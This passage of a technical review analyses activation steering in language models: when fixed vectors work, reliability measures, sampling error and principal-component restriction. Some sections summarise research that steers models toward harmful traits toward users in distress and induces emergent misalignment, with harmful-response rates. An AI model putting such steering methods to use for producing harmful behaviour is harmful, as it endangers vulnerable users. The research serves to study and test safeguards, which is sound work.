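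In 2024, *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* introduced a method of this kind, in which the added vector depends linearly on the activation. The paper tested it on a toy classification task, without language models. The method did better than fixed vectors when the activation space was tightly constrained and when steering required a more complex transformation. On easy tasks it was less data-efficient, as expected, because it has more to learn. *Steering Clear*, another toy study from 2024, also compares fixed vectors with more flexible methods, varying how densely features are packed and how many attributes have to change.

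Few steering tasks ask for a reversal. More often, the needed shifts point roughly the same way but differ in size. Cai and colleagues derive how much a fixed vector can then achieve. Let Δ(x) be the shift that input x needs, and let SNR be the squared length of the mean shift divided by the average squared deviation from it. If the output is equally sensitive at every input, the best fixed vector accounts for a share

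ρ = SNR / (1 + SNR)

of the total squared shift. Lengths here are measured with the sensitivity matrix, so errors that don't affect the output don't count. If every Δ(x) is a positive multiple of the same vector, the share becomes 1 / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. A CV of 0.5 gives 80%, and a CV of 2 gives 20%. In both cases one direction is enough, and everything the fixed vector misses comes from using the same strength on every input.

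Cai and colleagues saw this problem in the late layers of their models. Fixed vectors worked poorly there but well in early and middle layers, and longer training didn't noticeably close the gap. When they kept one direction per layer but let its strength depend on the activation, results improved at all four late layers they tested. A control with the same number of parameters but a constant strength did not improve them. The learned strengths in late layers were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the vector was effectively on for some tokens and off for others. Using up to 16 directions brought further gains, so late layers seem to need several directions as well as variable strength.

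This can still be consistent with the nearly constant final-layer shift that Raina and colleagues found after DPO. Raina and colleagues compared one activation per prompt, whereas Cai and colleagues applied their vectors at every token of long reasoning tasks. A shift can be similar at the end of many prompts and still vary a lot within a response.

How well a fixed vector works also depends on the teacher model it is meant to imitate. Fixed vectors reproduced the gains of teachers trained by reinforcement learning, but did much worse with the other kinds of teacher that Cai and colleagues tried. Fixed vectors, low-rank fine-tuning and full fine-tuning performed about equally well when the teacher was close to the original model, but full fine-tuning did best and fixed vectors did worst when it was further away.

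### Which claims hold for which behaviors

| Behavior | Some vector works on average | One vector works on every input | One vector accounts for the whole behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal from safety training | Yes, in two models | Not shown | Best case so far, though several vectors qualify |
| Refusal in general contexts | Unclear | Not shown | No, for the subspaces tested |
| Persona and style concepts | Often, after a search | Unlikely when granularity is high | Not tested |
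| Changes from preference tuning | Yes, at the final layer | Similar shifts across prompts, but no results by prompt | Not shown |
| Reasoning gains from reinforcement learning | Yes, except in late layers | Not shown | No, late layers need more than a fixed vector |
| Concepts in the cylinder experiments | Yes | No | Not tested |

The evidence is weakest in the column for every input, partly because most of these studies report only averages. They could fill in much of that column without new experiments by also reporting the share of inputs on which steering made the behavior less likely. Where that share is high, the results from late layers suggest varying the steering strength by input before adding more directions.

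## Does concentrated variance make steering more or less reliable?

Concentrated variance doesn't by itself make steering reliable or unreliable. The best predictors of reliability so far compare the length of the average activation difference with the total scatter around it, regardless of how many components that scatter is spread across. Concentration instead determines the direction of the error in a steering vector and how much that error varies between samples of pairs, which matters most when a researcher has few pairs. Unless otherwise noted, the matrix in this section is the difference covariance Σ_Δ.

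### Three ways to be unreliable

A steering vector can have a small average effect, push many inputs the wrong way, or stop working when the prompt changes. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured all three when most studies reported only averages. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes, and the chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion).

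For each question, the score difference is the score of the answer that shows the behavior minus the score of the answer that doesn't. The vector's steerability on that question is the slope of a straight line fitted to the score differences at seven multiples of the difference-in-means vector, from −1.5 to 1.5. A question with a negative slope is "anti-steerable", because the vector makes the answer that shows the behavior less likely.

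On several datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. The slopes sometimes formed two clusters, one below zero. Part of the spread came from the answer format. One corrigibility vector worked better when the wanted answer was labeled B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was labeled A, although the two labels were equally common in the training examples.

To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Datasets that were steerable with the original prompts usually stayed steerable (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), but the effects were smaller on average. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people often steer a model toward behavior it doesn't normally show.

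Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), even though the two models differ in size, architecture and training data. Later studies therefore looked for the cause in the activation differences each dataset produces.

### What the total scatter determines

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences Δ and their mean δ. Suppose every difference has the same length r. Since the average of Δ is δ, the average cosine is

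E[Δᵀδ] / (r‖δ‖) = ‖δ‖² / (r‖δ‖) = ‖δ‖ / r

Setting v = 0 in the earlier expansion of E‖Δ − v‖² gives r² = ‖δ‖² + tr Σ_Δ, so

agreement = √(‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + tr Σ_Δ))

The formula uses only the total scatter, so the agreement is the same whether that scatter lies in one component or a thousand. If ‖δ‖² = 4 and tr Σ_Δ = 96, the agreement is √(4/100), or 0.2. The average cosine between two distinct difference vectors, which Robertson and colleagues use to choose layers, is the square of the agreement, or 0.04.

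Very different datasets can have the same agreement. In each row of the table, all differences have length 10, δ has length 2 and the total scatter is 96.

| Each difference consists of | First component's share of the scatter | Cosines with δ | Differences that point against δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 along δ, plus 9.8 in a random direction orthogonal to it | tiny | all 0.2 | none |
| 2 along δ, plus or minus 9.8 along one fixed orthogonal direction | 100% | all 0.2 | none |
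| 10 along δ in 60% of pairs, 10 against it in the other 40% | 100% | 1 or −1 | 40% |

The scatter is equally concentrated in the last two rows, but only the last row has pairs that need a push in the opposite direction. Concentrated scatter that lies along δ is a warning sign for a fixed vector. A histogram of the cosines, like the one for corrigibility in *Curveball Steering*, can show whether the scatter lies along δ, which the average agreement and the explained variance cannot.

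### What concentration determines

In practice, a researcher estimates δ by averaging n observed differences. If the pairs are independent, the error of this estimate has covariance Σ_Δ / n. Its expected squared length is therefore tr Σ_Δ / n, which depends on the total variance but not on how concentrated that variance is. In the example above, the total variance is 96, so with 96 pairs the expected squared error is 1. If the error is roughly orthogonal to δ, the estimated vector has a squared length of about 4 + 1 = 5, and its cosine with δ is about 2/√5, or 0.89.

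Concentration does affect the error's direction, because sampling noise is larger along directions with larger eigenvalues, as in the earlier example of randomly split refusals. If one component orthogonal to δ holds 90% of the scatter, 90% of the expected squared error lies along that component. A typical steering vector would combine 2 units of the wanted change with about 0.95 units of one unwanted change, whose sign would be random. If 1,000 directions shared the scatter equally, the vector would typically contain only about 0.03 units of each.

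Concentration also makes the size of the error less predictable. For a Gaussian error, the ratio of the squared error's standard deviation to its mean is √(2/PR), where PR is the participation ratio of Σ_Δ. This ratio is about 4% when 1,000 directions share the scatter equally, so almost every sample of 96 pairs gives a cosine near 0.89. When one component holds 90% of the scatter, PR is about 1.23 and the ratio is 127%. Half of the samples then give a cosine above 0.94, but one in twenty gives one below about 0.73. Two teams could therefore use the same method with different pairs and get vectors of very different quality.

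The error's effect on the model's behavior depends on the sensitivity matrix G, and the average disturbance is ½ tr(GΣ_Δ) / n. If the output responds to only a few directions, an evenly spread error falls mostly outside them, while a concentrated error either misses them almost entirely or lies largely along one of them. If the nuisance direction were oriented at random, concentration would change the risk of a bad steering vector but not the average disturbance.

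The answer letters are an example of how a sensitive nuisance direction could arise. In the earlier example, each difference was b + ℓ or b − ℓ, where ℓ is the change from answering B to answering A. Multiple-choice tests compare the scores of the two letters, so they should be very sensitive to ℓ. If a researcher assigns the letters at random in 400 pairs, the numbers of As and Bs typically differ by about 20, which leaves about 5% of ℓ in the steering vector. Using exactly as many As as Bs removes ℓ entirely. Concentrated scatter can therefore be an advantage if the researcher knows its cause, because one factor is much easier to balance than many.

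A leftover letter direction could produce the kind of bias that Tan and colleagues found, but they describe their examples as equally split. More likely, the model responds differently to the same vector depending on which letter is correct, and a more accurate estimate of δ wouldn't fix that.

### Agreement and separation in 36 datasets

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether the geometry of the training activations predicts how well steering works. The experiments used 36 multiple-choice datasets and layer 13 of the Llama 2 chat model. Each vector was computed from 250 pairs and tested on 500 other questions. Steering moved about a third of the test questions the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Datasets with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the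 wrong way.

The second predictor was how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. Braun projected every activation onto that direction and computed the discriminability index

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the class means after projection, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. Larger values of d′ also went with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

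The variances in d′ come from the covariance of the activations within each class, not from Σ_Δ. Concentration can lower d′ only if the steering vector overlaps with the dominant component. Suppose the within-class covariance has eigenvalues 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and δ has length 4. If δ lies along the fifth axis, d′ is 4. If 5% of its squared length shifts to the first axis, the variance along δ rises from 1 to 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.45, and d′ falls to 1.7, even though the total scatter is unchanged.

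Braun also measured separation along two directions trained to tell the classes apart, one from logistic regression and one from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which corrects for within-class covariance. The classes barely overlapped along either direction, even in a dataset that was hard to steer. A flat boundary can almost always split 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even with random labels, so we would expect this separation whatever the model represents. Separating the training data along a trained direction is therefore poor evidence that steering along the mean difference will work. Across datasets, d′ along the LDA direction did not correlate significantly with d′ along the mean difference.

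The lengths of the steering vectors make the results on effect size harder to interpret. Individual differences had similar lengths across datasets, but the steering vectors did not. The average ratio of difference length to steering-vector length was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. By the formula above, these ratios correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so the vectors for the least steerable datasets were at most about half as long as those for the most steerable. A larger multiplier might have closed some of the gap in effect size.

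The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence. For small pushes, doubling the vector's length doubles the effect without changing its sign, so a short vector alone can't explain why half of the questions in some datasets moved the wrong way.

### Higher agreement doesn't always help

Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and some added five worked examples. These additions made the differences agree more closely, but didn't make steering more reliable. For every prompt type, steering moved 29% to 43% of the test questions the wrong way.

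A likely reason is that every positive prompt began with the same instruction, and every negative prompt with its opposite. This contrast adds nearly the same vector to every difference, which lengthens δ and raises the agreement whether or not that vector controls the model's answers. Agreement can therefore be useful for comparing datasets built in the same way and still be a poor target to optimize. Braun notes that the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the longer prompts because all the test questions used the original format.

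Steering vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Their results on individual questions matched much less, and for some prompt types were negatively correlated. A dataset's average steerability can therefore stay stable even when different vectors fail on different questions.

### How many pairs does a stable vector need?

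Braun drew random subsets of the training pairs and compared the steering vector from each subset with the one from all 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Vectors for the more steerable datasets converged with fewer pairs.

The error formula predicts both results. Let R be the ratio of difference length to steering-vector length. Since each subset comes from the same 500 pairs, the expected squared error relative to the full vector is proportional to 1/n − 1/500, and the cosine should be about

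1 / √(1 + (R² − 1)(1/n − 1/500))

| Pairs in the subset | R = 2 (most steerable) | R = 4 (among the least steerable) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Convergence speed is therefore mostly another way to measure directional agreement. It adds little independent evidence about why some behaviors are easier to steer.

By the same calculation, a vector computed from 250 pairs in a dataset with R = 4 should have a cosine of about 0.97 with the true mean difference. Unless the output is extremely sensitive to the remaining error, that error is too small to explain why steering moves half of the questions the wrong way. The unreliability comes instead from the mean difference itself, which is the wrong direction to steer for many of the questions.

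The direction of the sampling error therefore matters mainly for small datasets. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, vectors computed from 5 to 30 pairs varied enough to hide any real differences between prompt types. With 200 to 500 pairs, repeated samples gave vectors with cosine similarities above 0.99.

### Signal-to-noise ratio in six models

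Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, and measured steerability with the same slope as Tan and colleagues. They compared four predictors:

- **Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR)** is ‖δ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋), where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the positive and negative activations.
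- **Directional agreement** is the same measure that Braun used.
- **Manifold capacity** measures how easily the classes separate after a random projection. It equals 2/N, where N is the smallest number of random dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the classes with high probability.
- **Intrinsic dimension** estimates how many numbers are needed to describe where a difference lies among its neighbors. The estimate uses the distances from each difference to its two nearest neighbors.

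The table gives correlations with steerability. The first column shows the range across the six models, and the other two combine all the models.

| Predictor | Each model separately | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
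| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

SNR and directional agreement perform similarly because they measure nearly the same thing. If the two members of each pair were uncorrelated, tr Σ_Δ would equal tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋, and the agreement would be √(SNR / (1 + SNR)). In real pairs, both members share a question, so subtracting their activations usually cancels some of the scatter and raises the agreement above this value.

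Controlling for dataset compares layers within a dataset, which helps researchers decide where to steer. Controlling for layer compares datasets at the same depth, which helps them decide whether a behavior is worth trying to steer. SNR is useful for both decisions, although its rank correlation drops to 0.56 when controlling for dataset. Bhattarai and Alhanai didn't apply the two controls together. They also counted every combination of dataset and layer as a separate observation. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so the evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests.

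The length of the vector δ is also a confounder here. Steerability is the effect per multiple of δ, so a longer δ should give a steeper slope even if its direction is no better, and SNR has ‖δ‖² in its numerator. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator alone on the personality datasets and found that its correlation with steerability was 0.60 to 0.72 in the Qwen and Gemma models, but only −0.03 and 0.12 in the two Llama models. The correlation for SNR was 0.58 to 0.81 across all six models. Dividing by the scatter therefore adds information in most models, but length could account for much of the result in Qwen and Gemma. In Qwen3-4B, the numerator alone did better than SNR.

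*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the mean difference and steering quality across 50 behaviors. It scored how strongly the model's responses expressed each trait, instead of measuring a slope. Its result fits the Llama results better than the Qwen and Gemma results. The result doesn't contradict the SNR findings, because the study didn't compare the size of the mean difference with the scatter.

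### Intrinsic dimension is not explained variance

Intrinsic dimension is the closest measure to concentration in either study. It was the weakest predictor of steerability, and the correlation changed sign between types of dataset. It ranged from −0.29 to −0.07 for personality, 0.19 to 0.55 for truthfulness, and 0.40 to 0.62 for safety. The correlation also nearly disappeared after controlling for layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that it mostly reflects how the geometry changes with depth.

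Intrinsic dimension and explained variance can disagree completely, so this result doesn't show that explained variance is a poor predictor. If the differences lie on a closed loop that winds through 20 orthogonal axes, their intrinsic dimension is 1, because a single number gives the position on the loop, but their variance can be spread evenly over 20 principal components. A Gaussian cloud with eigenvalues 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 5, even though its first component explains 90% of the variance.

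### Does separation show that the direction is right?

Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that SNR predicts steerability because it indicates how well δ recovers the model's true direction for the behavior. They tested this with artificial activations that contained a known target direction v₀ and 20 to 120 other active features. The average strength of v₀ differed between positive and negative examples, while the other features had the same distribution in both. Across 6,000 runs, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated vector and v₀. Its correlation with the number of active features was −0.33, and it had essentially no correlation with the overlap between features.

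The setup makes this outcome almost inevitable. The other features have the same average in both classes, so the true mean difference lies exactly along v₀, and only sampling error can pull the estimate away from it. With 400 pairs, the expected cosine is about

√(‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + tr Σ_Δ / 400))

which rises as the signal grows relative to the scatter. The experiment confirms that averaging works better when the data are less noisy. It leaves out the harder case, in which the mean difference itself is wrong. If the positive examples were also longer or more polite than the negative ones, δ would include those features however many pairs the researcher collected, and the SNR could still be high.

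Even a cleanly separated concept can be impossible to steer at a given layer if the model's output doesn't respond to the direction. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained classifiers on factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B. The classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but adding the difference-in-means vector at early layers had no effect on the probability of the target answer.

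A better predictor came from applying the model's unembedding matrix at each layer and counting how often the correct next token had the highest score. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the peak of this measure across layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, it was only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, but it stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. The experiments covered only single-token answers, so the measure may not work as well for traits such as honesty, which have no single correct next token.

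### How to test explained variance directly

Neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether explained variance predicts steering success. SNR isn't a substitute for explained variance, because class covariances with eigenvalues 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1 give the same SNR as ones with five eigenvalues of 20. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured only the average effect, so their results don't show whether steering moves some questions the wrong way or whether it transfers to new prompts.

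To test fairly whether concentration predicts anything that total scatter doesn't, a researcher would take the same number of pairs from each dataset and compute the directional agreement, the first component's share of Σ_Δ, and the overlap between that component and δ. Equal numbers matter because small samples make a spectrum look more concentrated. The steering vectors should also have the same length, so that longer ones don't have an advantage. The researcher would then predict the share of wrong-way questions in new datasets, first from agreement alone and then with the other two measures added.

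With only 36 datasets, this comparison could miss a modest effect. After controlling for agreement, the correlation would have to be about 0.33 to reach the usual 5% threshold for significance. Braun's convergence experiment, which drew 25 random subsets of each size, could provide a second check. Among datasets with similar overall agreement, the cosines should vary more between subsets for those with a lower participation ratio.

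Altering the steering vectors directly would give stronger evidence. A researcher could take a vector estimated from several hundred pairs and add an error of fixed length, either along the first component of Σ_Δ or along a random mixture of the later ones. If both errors were orthogonal to the original vector, the two altered vectors would have the same cosine with it. If the error along the first component then caused more questions to move the wrong way, concentrated scatter would make vectors built from few pairs less reliable.

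## Should a steering vector be restricted to the top components or kept out of them?

Neither rule works in general. The top components (of the activation covariance, unless otherwise noted) may hold the useful part of a steering vector or the harmful part, depending on the behavior and on how the researcher built the vector, and the spectrum isn't enough to tell which. The most successful filter described below chooses directions by comparing the target concept with other concepts, not by their total variance.

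### Two opposite recipes

Let the columns of U be the first k principal components. Any steering vector v splits into two orthogonal parts:

v = UUᵀv + (I − UUᵀ)v

Restriction adds only the first part to the model, and exclusion adds only the second.

The argument for restricting v to the top components is that they hold what the model normally represents, so the rest of v is noise that moves activations to values later layers rarely receive. This is plausible if pushes are measured in standard deviations, because a push of a given length spans the most standard deviations along the low-variance directions.

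The case for keeping a steering vector out of the top components is that they hold structure most texts share, such as grammar, so disturbing them damages fluency. The split-injection experiments on the unembedding spectrum gave this idea mixed support, and results differed between models.

Restricting a steering vector to the top components or keeping it out of them can each fail, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the measured mean difference is (4, 3).

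- In one case, the first axis is the topic of the text and the second is politeness, which the researcher wants to increase. The polite examples happen to be about cooking more often, and this adds 4 along the topic axis. Keeping only the first component gives (4, 0), which changes the topic and contains no politeness. Excluding it gives (0, 3), the correct vector.
- In the other case, politeness lies along the first axis, and the 3 along the second comes from an accident of formatting. Keeping the first component now gives the correct vector, (4, 0), and excluding it leaves only the accident.

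The covariance and the measured vector are identical in both cases, so no rule based on those two alone can be right both times.

Sampling noise is easier to analyze. As in the earlier example of randomly split refusals, top components that explain a share w of the examples' variance also contain a share w of the expected squared error in the mean difference. If they contain a share s of the true vector's squared length, restricting the steering vector to them multiplies its signal-to-noise ratio by s/w, and removing them from it multiplies the ratio by (1 − s)/(1 − w).

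Suppose the top components explain 60% of the variance but hold 20% of the true vector. Restricting the vector to them cuts the ratio to a third of its original value, and excluding them doubles it. Restriction therefore improves the ratio only if the top components hold a larger share of the vector than of the variance. The vectors that Cai and colleagues trained are far from meeting this condition, with 1 to 2% of their squared length in the top 10% of components, which always hold at least 10% of the variance.

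### Restricting eight vectors at once

In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) restricted steering vectors to the top components to build models that respond badly to people in distress, so that they could test safeguards. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each of eight harmful traits, such as minimizing emotional distress or romanticizing loss. They wanted to add all the vectors together, each at the layer where it worked best, but even a single vector could make the text incoherent at strength 2.

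To limit the damage, they ran 500 prompts, some related to the traits and some general, and recorded the activation at each prompt's last token. A singular value decomposition of these activations gave a matrix B whose k rows are the leading directions. They then projected each steering vector:

v_projected = Bᵀ(Bv)

The product Bv gives the vector's k coordinates in the subspace, and Bᵀ turns them back into a full-dimensional vector. This is the restriction formula above with U = Bᵀ.

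Chia and colleagues tested ranks of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, plus a full-rank control without projection, at varying steering strengths. For each model, they selected one setting that favored coherence and one that favored the traits. Language models scored coherence and the traits from 0 to 100. The trait scores in the table are averages over eight steered traits for the first two models and seven for Qwen3-14B.

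| Model and setting | Rank | Strength | Trait score | Coherence, single replies | Coherence, 20-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | – | – | 11.4 | 95.9 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, for coherence | 256 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, for traits | 128 | 1.5 | 43.6 | 88.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, unsteered | – | – | 5.8 | 95.2 | 92.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, for coherence | 32 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
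| Qwen2.5-1.5B, for traits | 64 | 1.0 | 40.2 | 77.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, unsteered | – | – | 8.8 | 95.4 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, for coherence | 256 | 1.0 | 38.9 | 93.1 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, for traits | 128 | 1.0 | 28.0 | 85.7 | 62.7 |

The projected vectors work. In Llama, the more cautious setting nearly triples the trait score and lowers coherence by less than 3 points on single replies. Although the search included the full-rank control, every selected setting used a projection that removed at least 90% of the dimensions.

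But the projection also shortens the vectors, and the formula doesn't restore their length. A randomly oriented vector projected onto 256 of 4,096 dimensions keeps about a quarter of its length. The weakest nonzero strength in the search was 1, so the projected vectors could steer more gently than any full-rank vector the team tried. Some of the gain in coherence may come from this gentler steering. Scaling the original vector down to the length of the projected one would separate the effect of shortening the vector from the effect of removing the other dimensions.

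If the discarded directions caused the incoherence, a lower rank should give more coherent text at the same strength. The selected settings don't show a consistent pattern. In Qwen3-14B, rank 128 gave less coherent text than rank 256. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, ranks 32 and 64 gave equally coherent single replies, but rank 32 was much better in long conversations.

The selection for traits also failed in Qwen3-14B. The setting chosen for stronger traits scored lower than the other setting on all seven traits, although its replies to users in crisis did receive worse safety ratings (2.8 against 3.5 on a five-point scale).

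The choice of subspace is also open to question. The selected ranks captured roughly 60% of the activation variance or more, so as much as 40% may lie outside the subspace, and the projection may remove directions along which the model's activations normally vary. The method as described doesn't subtract the mean before the decomposition, so the leading direction may be mostly the mean activation. And the subspace comes from the last token of each prompt, whereas the trait vectors are averages over response tokens, where activations may vary along different directions.

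### Low-rank vectors and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reproduces this effect without changing the model's weights. It computes the average difference between the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same 6,000 coding requests, then adds it to the base model's activations.

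They also tested vectors built from the top principal components of those differences. These components come from the difference covariance matrix, where each difference compares two models on the same text. The low-rank vector is the sum of the first k components, weighted by explained variance and rescaled to the length of the mean difference.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-27B on 313 harmful requests, with the same strength and layers throughout. A response counts only if it is harmful and coherent.

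| Steering vector | Harmful and coherent responses |
|---|---|
| First component | 0% |
| First 2 | 3.8% |
| First 3 | 7.0% |
| First 5 | 8.6% |
| First 7 | 9.9% |
| First 10 | 13.4% |
| First 15 | 13.1% |
| Mean difference | 33.6% |

The paper's main comparison gives a lower rate for the mean difference, 23.3%, with what appear to be the same settings. Even against that figure, the best low-rank vector has less than 60% of the effect. The curve levels off at ten components, well below the mean difference, so these vectors are missing much of what makes the mean difference work. This counts against the paper's interpretation of the leveling-off as a sign that the harmful directions are concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace.

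This may be because centering removes the mean difference from the matrix before the decomposition. The weights then depend on how much the differences vary along each component, not on how much of the mean difference lies along it.

Suppose two components explain 80% and 5% of the variance, and the mean difference lies entirely along the second. Their weights are 0.94 and 0.06, so the combined vector has a cosine of about 0.06 with the mean difference. Projecting the mean difference onto the same two components would recover it exactly. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for or against restriction. It does suggest that the component with the most variance isn't the one that matters here, since it had no measured effect even at the full length of the mean difference.

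Side effects make the 0% score harder to interpret, because a vector can get that score by leaving the model harmless or by making its responses incoherent. A separate test, which applied the mean difference to layers 0 to 15, produced both outcomes. At strength 1, all the responses were coherent and almost none were harmful. The rate of harmful responses peaked at 37% at strength 2.5. It fell to zero at strength 5, because only 1% of the responses were still coherent.

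The study reports separate results for coherence and unrequested code in answers for the mean difference, but not for the low-rank vectors, so we can't tell whether truncation reduces side effects. The mean difference scored about 10 on a 100-point scale for unrequested code, compared with 69 for the fine-tuned model, so steering carried over less of the original coding task.

One control helps to interpret the mean difference. Steering with a vector computed the same way from a model fine-tuned on secure code produced no harmful responses, and nearly all the responses were coherent.

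### Following a curve inside the subspace

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) looked for a better steering path within the top components in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded its activations at layer 28. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis, averaged them for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop with the days in order.

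To steer from one day to another, they replaced the model's activation with points along the curve. For comparison, they used points on the straight line between the same two averages. Adding a growing multiple of a difference-in-means vector would produce this same line. At each of 50 points, they recorded the model's probabilities for the possible answers.

The most likely answer moves through Tuesday and Wednesday along the curve from Monday to Thursday, but along the straight line the probability jumps between days that aren't next to each other. For each path, Wurgaft and colleagues summed the distances between the output probabilities and the nearest ones on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs.

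| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The outputs on the straight path were on average 2.8 times as far from normal. Restricting the steering vector to the top components wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a projection only keeps activations in a flat subspace, and the activations that normally occur may fill only a thin curve within it. For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the center and about 0.8 from the nearest day. The line lies in the same plane as the circle, so projecting it onto that plane doesn't move the midpoint any closer to a day.

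The curve works better only at intermediate strengths, because both paths end at the same activation. This advantage also depends on knowing the order of the values between the endpoints, which is easy for months but harder for a trait such as honesty.

In a second experiment, the team started from a sequence of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce them. These activations followed the fitted curve more closely than the straight line did, which supports a connection between the curve and the model's behavior. But the search covered only the first 32 components. The team assumed this restriction was safe but didn't test it, and activations outside those components might have worked equally well.

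### Choosing directions by contrast

In the politeness example, the researcher could learn that the first axis is topic by looking at examples of other concepts, which also vary in topic. Contrastive Covariance Steering, a five-step method by Xenos and colleagues, uses this idea.

1. Average the activations over the tokens of each prompt, then over the prompts for each concept, to get a class mean μ_c. Average the class means to get a common center μ_G.
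2. Compute the target's displacement from this center, δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.
3. For every class, compute the scatter S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples.
4. Subtract the average scatter of the other classes from the target's: A = S_t − r · (average of the other S_c). The number r sets how heavily the other classes count.
5. Keep the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of W, and steer with v = WWᵀδ_t.

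To apply this to the example, let δ_t be (4, 3), and let the target's examples have variances of 100 and 1 around their own mean. Adding δ_tδ_tᵀ gives

S_t = [[116, 12], [12, 10]]

The leading eigenvector of this matrix points within 7 degrees of the topic axis, so restriction to the target's own top component would keep the topic and lose most of the politeness. Now suppose the other classes have an average scatter of 130 along the topic axis and 2 along the politeness axis. With r = 1,

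A = [[−14, 12], [12, 8]]

Its leading eigenvector is about (0.40, 0.92). Projecting δ_t onto it reduces the topic's share of the squared length from 64% to 16%. With r = 3, the share falls below 1%.

The method assumes that whatever the other concepts share is unwanted. If politeness lay along the first axis and the other concepts varied along it too, the same calculation would remove politeness. Emotions may share something useful, such as intensity. Xenos and colleagues chose r for each concept by cross-validation, and in 5 of 21 combinations of model and emotion the best value was zero. Setting r to zero turns off the contrast and restricts the vector to the top directions of the target's own scatter.

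With only two classes, the displacements of their means from the center are equal and opposite, so δδᵀ is the same for both. At r = 1 these terms cancel, and A depends only on the difference in how the two classes spread around their own means. The mean difference therefore doesn't affect which subspace the method keeps, although the method still projects the mean difference onto that subspace.

Xenos and colleagues tested the method by deliberately adding a topic bias to the training data. For each of ten concepts, they built two training sets of the same size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic group. They scored the results with AxBench, a benchmark in which a model has to work a given concept into its answers. The score combines ratings from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

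| Vector built from the skewed set | Cosine with the topic direction | AxBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement δ_t, unprojected | 0.849 | 0.306 |
| Contrastive projection | 0.071 | 0.543 |
| Displacement with the known topic direction removed | 0 | 0.583 |

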